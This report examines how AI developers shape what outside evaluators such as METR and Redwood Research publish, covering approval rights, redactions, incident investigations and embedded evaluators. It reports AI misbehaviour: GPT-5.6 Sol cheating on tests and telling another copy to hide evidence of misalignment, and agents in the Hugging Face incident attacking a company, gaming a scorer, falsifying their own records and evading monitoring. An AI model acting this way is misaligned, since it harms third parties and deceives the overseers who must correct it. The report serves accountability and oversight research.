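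Anthropic could veto publication of the March review entirely. It could also redact sensitive information, but METR could tell readers if it did. METR made one change as a result, rephrasing a minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its model between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR said the missing information was not essential to any major conclusion. In the published text, METR still disagrees with Anthropic, saying that these changes may have been large enough to undermine the comparison with Opus 4.5 on which Anthropic partly relied. The text does not disclose how large the changes were.

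Other facts that Anthropic had shared privately did appear, including some awkward for the company. METR reported that Anthropic's experiments on whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that a scan for bad incentives in training had failed on 4% of the training environments, though Anthropic had done a basic human check of those. These would have been obvious passages to cut if Anthropic had used its review to protect its reputation.

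METR was more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from almost impossible to nearly even odds. Anthropic had also followed up individually with the five employees who first gave more worrying answers.

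Anthropic's report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, the company told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the published statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Anthropic again had a veto over METR's review, and this time it requested no redactions.

METR did agree with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. So Anthropic had allowed publication of harsh criticism of its evidence, but had not faced the decision of whether to allow publication of a finding that its model was dangerous.

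Throughout both 2026 reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use, because outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared. METR has said it wants future agreements to limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess whole companies periodically and combine the results into a public report on the industry. In the first such report, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing or permitting it.

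METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report without needing the companies' approval, and their comments on the draft led to small corrections and some additional information.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. This finding was more worrying than those in the evaluations OpenAI had approved. One case cannot show that the missing approval right made the difference, because METR also had broader evidence and asked a different question. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and broad access let METR state its conclusion without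 the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

The companies still had considerable influence through their redactions, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In its redaction statement, METR says the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the report. It admits that this was a subjective judgment, and that the companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims without notice to readers. A removed detail that makes no difference to the risk of a rogue deployment might still help a regulator judge how well a company follows its own rules.

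Because companies could exit silently, readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then left after seeing its private report. The option also gave each participant some leverage in negotiations with METR over redactions, since a company that disliked the outcome could leave. METR offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it says the same concern made it slower to contest redactions.

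That concern also affected what METR wrote. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies. Careful authors often drop weak and irrelevant claims, but it is troubling that METR gives its relationships with the companies as a reason and does not mention dropping equally weak claims that flattered them. If it applied the stricter standard only to criticism, the report would make the companies look slightly better than the evidence did, even if every sentence were true.

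METR's internal rules encourage similar restraint. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) includes a paraphrased extract of these rules, which bar staff from commenting on AI companies based on non-public information. Staff may discuss specific points that public evidence supports, but should avoid overall judgments of a company. They should also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to something, because outsiders could then work out by elimination what it can access. These rules help persuade companies to share secrets with METR, but they often prevent the outsiders who know most about a company from saying whether they trust it.

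### OpenAI's legal power and the informal understanding

In June 2026, a month after the Frontier Risk Report, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, again under an approval right. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. It also provided setup instructions for its coding software and updated answers to the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report.

METR had already described the same informal understanding, that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it had a similar understanding with Anthropic in October 2025. The understanding with OpenAI covered only the purpose of the review. OpenAI kept its legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, but METR could freely publish conclusions based only on public information.

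OpenAI had control over most of what mattered in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating had made METR's time estimates unreliable. When METR excluded the attempts where the model cheated, its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR therefore relied partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, and inferred from this that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because the scores came from OpenAI, OpenAI could probably have blocked METR from publishing either that conclusion or the opposite one.

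METR's discussion of the model's behaviour also relied on confidential material. OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. The post included this, so OpenAI did approve some unwelcome facts. METR interpreted them fairly kindly, arguing that if OpenAI could detect and report this misbehaviour, it would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR added that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them, and that outsiders could not check this without deep access to internal systems.

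METR defends the arrangement on practical grounds. It thinks it is useful for developers to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them secret, and reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental leaks. It also wants to try out evaluation methods without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship. This defense is somewhat persuasive, given how much METR's access improved between 2023 and 2026.

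The published cases support METR's claim that the reviews were mostly about confidentiality. The known changes removed technical details, transcripts and references to drafts, but criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in. However, none of the evaluations subject to approval concluded that a model was too dangerous to release or that its developer should stop using it. Developers can easily honour an informal understanding when an evaluation concludes that risk is low, but it is still unknown how one would use its legal right of approval against a report that threatened a major release.

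### Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio

Other evaluators tested some of the same models, and the public learned about their work largely through developers. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for covert and deceptive behaviour. Irregular tested whether the model could evade detection, attack simulated networks, and find and exploit software vulnerabilities. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, used automated evaluations and manual red-teaming. The Future of Life Institute lists all three evaluators but mentions a separate full report only for METR.

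METR has also been unusually informative about the review process. An account like Sato's list of redactions lets readers tell whether the developer barely changed a report or substantially shortened it. The institute's entries on Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio contain no such information.

Better access does not necessarily lead to more public information. The institute recorded these terms for testing before release in its late-2025 comparison:

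| Developer and model | Deepest access given to an outside tester | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box, safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated |

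A "base" model has not yet had safety training. By these figures, xAI gave its testers more time than OpenAI did, and equally deep access. But because xAI did not name the testers, outsiders cannot look for their reports. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI said it commissioned no external testing before release. The later comparison has no information on Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

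The earlier survey also gave companies the option of promising in advance to reproduce an independent report in the model card without redactions, a stronger commitment than any in METR's agreements. OpenAI did not select it. Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, did, but it also selected an option under which the company publishes the report after possible redactions. It declined to name its testers and said that it "intended" to share its model with them. Its answer is weak evidence of what happened in practice because there is no named report to compare with the promise.

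A developer that keeps records of the tests can also learn what a report will contain before the evaluator sends a draft. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should not undermine an evaluation by storing or analysing a tester's inputs and outputs without express permission. Anthropic says it uses settings that prevent storage for external evaluations, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they do not log or retain the tests. OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible, but this was not in place for the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that let METR see the model's raw reasoning.

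### Government institutes

Government institutes, which might be expected to publish more freely than nonprofits that depend on a developer's goodwill, have had substantial access to models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the American institute tested o3's cyber and biological capabilities, and that the British one tested those as well as chemical capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. Both institutes later tested GPT-5. The British institute also studied an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of self-preservation and awareness of being tested, and varied key features of the test scenarios to see what affected the model's behaviour.

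OpenAI did not say in its survey answers that the institutes had more freedom to publish than other evaluators. The questionnaire asked companies to explain any differences between evaluators' terms. OpenAI answered that publishing pre-release results required its approval, and it made no exception for governments. It said it reported the findings of outside testers, including the institutes, in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The institutes' own agreements may still give them rights that OpenAI did not mention.

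According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic published its own summary of the British institute's findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it did with the findings of Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

A government institute that can brief officials privately also needs a public report less than METR does, because publishing is the main way a nonprofit can influence people outside the company it has tested.

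## What could outsiders report after incidents at AI companies?

After a serious incident, the developer holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose from a full account. Outside investigators need the developer's consent to see the records, just as evaluators need it to test an unreleased model.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents began exchanging messages while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were responsible.

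OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did the work. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators published the terms of their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for their analysis.

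### The agreed questions and dates

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It also shifted some attention from OpenAI to a test that other people had designed.

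All other questions were out of scope, so the investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. They also could not assess OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes.

METR had published a much more ambitious proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR wanted, which can be compared with what the investigators got:

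| METR's proposal for a full investigation | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved |
| See complete transcripts or environments | Selected transcripts at first, a nearly complete set on the last visit |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
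| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Ideally, remove parts of the training data to study their influence | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months if necessary | Six days on site |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't access the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR's proposal had also allowed for narrower first investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI's terms fit that kind of investigation better than a search for root causes.

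OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators were not allowed to check the first claim, but they found support for the second in the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face's account. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

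The agents also misbehaved before and after those dates. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could mention these facts, which OpenAI had already made public, but could not examine them. This limited even their answer on concealment, one of the seven agreed questions. They found no agent that had managed to alter the earlier parts of its own record by 13 July, but could not rule out that one did so later, when the agents had more access.

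The exclusion of other incidents also mattered by early September, when the press was reporting on a German wiki that OpenAI agents had hijacked. According to Fortune (2026), Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it had refused to answer. METR and Redwood could not have told the representatives, because their terms ruled out asking whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

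### From two days to six

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

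On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they were willing to use the data they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August to work on the existing data.

After that visit, the investigators estimated how much was missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. In their next draft, they warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the investigators' transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them to return a third time.

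On 15 and 16 August they received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search similar to one they had proposed. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced each one. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records, so a report based on the two planned days would have missed this. All the report's graphs also rely on the fuller set. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work and taking the sampling result seriously, but it did so after outsiders had found the gap, and investigators with less time or technical skill might have missed it.

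The evidence also stayed at OpenAI, so the investigators could not return to it when they revised the report elsewhere. They added one anecdote off site and could not confirm that the agent in it had carried out its plan. They had time to read only a fraction of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). They therefore delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, so the report's anecdotes might be too charitable to them.

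### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement, which it had agreed at the outset to let the investigators describe. This exception was an important concession compared with OpenAI's published confidentiality clause and the terms METR and Redwood accepted for their monitoring review that summer.

OpenAI sent redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August. It also made general comments on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

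The most noticeable cut was to the agents' chains of thought. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They put paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets inside them where they were unsure what the original meant.

Paraphrasing makes the conclusions about motive harder to check. Raw reasoning is often fragmentary and ambiguous, and a paraphrase reflects the investigators' interpretation of it. Readers need the original words to judge for themselves whether an agent understood that it was doing something wrong. The marking at least shows them which quotations to treat with more caution.

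Other redactions removed technical context. OpenAI cut some information about how it had trained and used the main model, and figures that would have revealed how long the agents ran. When reporting how often the agents' working environments restarted, the investigators warned that they may have rounded the counts in a way they were "intentionally not describing". They calculated that such restarts had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time from the records, but said this overstated the lost activity, which they put at 3 to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the lower estimate.

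None of these redactions obviously protects OpenAI's reputation. The details about training and running times could plausibly help a competitor, and at least one redaction concealed the name of a Hugging Face account. But outsiders know only about the redactions that the investigators marked.

### How the redaction statement works

Like the Frontier Risk Report, the Hugging Face report contains a redaction statement. Its first page states that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

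When OpenAI removed something, the two sides first tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the gap. If they agreed, the investigators put that wording where the information had been. If they could not agree and the redaction was important, the investigators would have had to state on the first page that something important was missing, even if they could not say what. This gave OpenAI a reason to compromise, since a vague warning at the top of the report could look worse than a specific description further down.

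Readers can therefore infer that the investigators didn't knowingly leave any important redaction unmarked. OpenAI may still have removed a lot, because the investigators, as in the Frontier Risk Report, judged importance only in relation to their own conclusions, which here concerned seven narrow questions.

The statement also doesn't cover evidence that OpenAI never provided. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but nobody outside the company could compare them with the originals. The statement doesn't cover changes the investigators made to the tone or emphasis of their own text, either. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the report, prints the dates in scope directly above the statement, which helps readers see how limited the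 assurance is.

OpenAI later told Reuters that it usually redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. If so, part of this arrangement is OpenAI's normal practice, though someone still has to decide which redactions are major.

### The investigators' admission

In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that they had considered METR's relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redactions, but that they stood by their substantive claims and their conclusions on the questions in scope.

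Both statements can be true, since investigators can soften a report without writing anything false. But the footnote does not identify the judgment calls, so readers don't know how to correct for them. METR's similar admission about the Frontier Risk Report had at least described the kinds of claims that were left out.

Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost". The same pressure could affect praise as well as criticism. The report calls the exercise an excellent precedent, but its authors wanted to encourage more such invitations.

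Even if the investigators softened parts of their report under this pressure, they left in findings that were very embarrassing for OpenAI. They wrote that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when it began quickly joined in. They also searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human, and found only a handful that briefly considered it and none that did.

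### Criticism, and the case for a limited investigation

Some commenters on the published report thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. They also objected to the word "independent", since OpenAI chose which questions to permit, could redact the answers, and could decline to invite the same people again. In their view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to real scrutiny. Several still praised the investigators for what they achieved under these terms.

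Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected intellectual property as an excuse. She pointed out that outside reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. Her comparison is a good argument that close inspection and trade secrets can coexist. But METR and Redwood were there by invitation and lacked the legal powers that safety inspectors have in those industries.

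OpenAI's use of the report in replying to a member of Congress lends some support to the commenters' complaint. Representative Casar had asked the company for the agents' logs and for answers about several incidents. In a follow-up letter, he complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August left out the logs and pointed him to its own publications and the work by METR and Redwood. That work covered only one of the incidents, and METR and Redwood had no authority to release the logs.

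Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) went further in a letter of 9 September, accusing OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability. According to TechSpot, he also asked the company about restrictions on independent investigators. Blumenthal was promoting his own bill to mandate independent audits, but he also cited a warning from safety researchers, including those OpenAI had relied on for this investigation, that changes to the chain of thought in its newer Astra model could make similar investigations harder. Better publication terms would be of limited use if future investigators could no longer read an agent's reasoning.

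The best argument for accepting OpenAI's terms is that the public would otherwise have learned less about the attack. As Forlini noted, OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt it had given the agents and included none of the messages its staff had shown at Black Hat. The report did cover events before and after the attack that the outsiders could not examine. But METR and Redwood published the agents' reasoning, including thirty verbatim excerpts, and described their methods in enough detail for readers to see where the analysis was weak.

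The investigators also found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the test's answers before they broke into Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. This corrected the accepted explanation, reported by The Decoder in July drawing on OpenAI's account, that the agents broke in to steal the answers. A developer that only guarded its answer keys more carefully would therefore leave the main motive in place.

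The report's speed also counts in OpenAI's favour, since it appeared about six weeks after the attack ended, while legislators and journalists were still asking what had happened. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* suggested listening to the AI industry's own pleas for a slowdown. METR could also discuss the incident with Congress, and its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

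So the investigation left the public much better informed about the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's report alone would have. But the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's conduct, including why its monitoring failed and whether its fixes were adequate.

### Incidents during Irregular's tests

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. On 29 July, Hugging Face published a technical account with code and evidence. The evidence came from its own systems, so it did not need to ask OpenAI for access.

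Other incidents in 2026 occurred during tests by Irregular, and some took longer to become public. Meta disclosed an incident in August. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May, but only after the press had reported it.

It is not known whether confidentiality terms delayed either disclosure. Irregular's contracts with the two companies are not public. If they resemble OpenAI's, Irregular would have needed permission to describe what it saw. Reuters has seen a contract with similar restrictions, but did not link it to these incidents.

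Even a strict NDA would not fully explain the silence. A clause that protects Google's information restricts Irregular, and Google can normally waive it. Google could therefore have announced the May incident itself unless some other duty prevented it. It may have needed time to investigate, considered the event minor, or preferred not to publicise it. The same possibilities apply to Meta. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know when each company learned of its incident and whether Irregular ever asked for permission to speak.

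## What may evaluators working inside AI companies publish?

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems, records or staff, and can look for problems before they cause an incident. OpenAI tested this arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

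METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and on 22 October they published only a broad summary. CNA reported that the two groups had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which agents could have used to escape monitoring or get around security restrictions. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

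OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the public summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI had good reason to keep the weak points of its monitoring out of the summary, but the limit on disclosing redactions is harder to defend. If the summary doesn't mention some part of the monitoring system, readers can't tell whether the researchers never tested it, found nothing wrong, or found a flaw that OpenAI cut from the summary. METR and Redwood did at least tell readers about the restriction, and they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

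The same two organisations had better terms for the Hugging Face investigation, which began at OpenAI while the pilot was still running. Those terms let them mark redactions. They may have been better because Congress and the press were waiting for an account of the attack, while few outsiders were waiting for a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

The summary was also three months out of date when it appeared. It covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise. According to METR, one of its staff had already run a similar test at Anthropic, spending three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems. The staff member also found new vulnerabilities and published an account in March.

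### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, who he said should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

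According to Reuters, OpenAI thinks developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also thinks assessors should control their findings and developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

Neither promise ruled out redactions. Amodei's promise covered "key findings", which need not include the evidence for them, and OpenAI's explicitly allowed for secrecy. A developer could technically keep either promise while removing most of the facts behind an evaluator's published conclusion.

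Developers could still edit some evaluators' work. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. This did not break Amodei's promise, which covered embedded evaluations and not pre-release tests like this one.

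### The October negotiations

In mid-October, however, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had, as recently as 5 October, wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people with knowledge of the private talks. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

The parties discussed two ways to keep evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals: having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But staff may speak less freely if a colleague is watching, and because few organisations are qualified to do this work, the ban would leave some developers without experienced evaluators.

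There is some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, even if its staff are trustworthy.

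Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and pointed to its standard practice of letting evaluators disclose major redactions.

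These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they seem to. Anthropic objected to a description of "all" its discussions but confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text, but it could still have wanted a lot of control over parts of it. The summary of the monitoring pilot, published later that month, showed that OpenAI had not always followed the practice it called standard.

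### The resulting agreements

Anthropic had named Faculty, the AI business of Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, and it announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal:

| Developer and evaluator | Duration | Access | Funding | Whom the evaluator may interview | Redaction | What the evaluator may publish |
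|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Faculty | Not reported | Under discussion in October | Anthropic pays | Staff, in principle; details unsettled | Not reported | Unsettled; Anthropic usually wants approval for new evaluators |
| Anthropic, METR | Not reported | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, with some exclusions | METR takes no payment | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Only in narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a veto |
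| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Not reported | Staff on an approved list; others once OpenAI is involved | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; facts learned from staff need attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI, METR | Not reported | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR takes no payment | Not reported | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
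| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Not reported | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Confidential information | Findings, except results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not reported | Internal models and systems, for study during training | Not reported | Not reported | Confidential information | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

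### METR and Faculty at Anthropic

METR has the strongest publication terms in the table. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators are meant to see safety information that the company will not publish, such as details of computing power and training, and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as examples. But according to Clubic and NDTV, METR's team does not have access to those. Anthropic could therefore remove very little from a report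 if the categories cover little else, but if they also cover training methods and computing power, it could remove most of the evidence on how fast its models are improving.

Anthropic excludes model architecture because METR's staff may also work for other companies. Clubic reported that Anthropic generally tries to share even the architecture, after internal approval, when a question is important enough. METR also has to keep the embedded team separate from the rest of the organisation, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation lets METR work at OpenAI as well, which a strict ban on serving two developers would have prevented.

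Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, but American examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so METR may have more freedom to publish.

Anthropic will fund Faculty's work directly, and Tom's Guide pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and this partnership seems to be the kind of business they warn against. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters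 that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". If Faculty starts with the terms Anthropic usually wants for new evaluators, it will need Anthropic's approval for reports that Anthropic is paying for.

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, already works under such terms. According to NDTV, it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Restricting a new evaluator at first makes some sense, since it may misunderstand what it sees. But the prospect of better terms also gives the evaluator a reason not to upset Anthropic in its first report, and Anthropic could correct misunderstandings by commenting on a draft, without the power to block publication.

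### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published a report that shows how much a developer can remove even without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The project's redaction terms were also broader than the programme's, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

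METR received internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. It also said Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

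A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These findings were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown and which planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Anthropic did not keep them out of the reports, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table or notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. It added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

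Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR on how the missing material bears on that conclusion. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. They matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Another expert would probably have reached METR's conclusion from clearer evidence, but might have interpreted this evidence differently and can't examine it.

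McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the exact causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

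The argument about a roadmap is serious, because a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to every rival. But the argument also fits Anthropic's commercial interest, so the company's redactions would look much the same whichever reason mattered more. METR has seen the removed material, so it can at least judge whether the stated reason applies.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR, and each centres on a particular task. OpenAI said that, depending on what an evaluation needs, assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the people responsible for the work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI's claim that this would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI also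 said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

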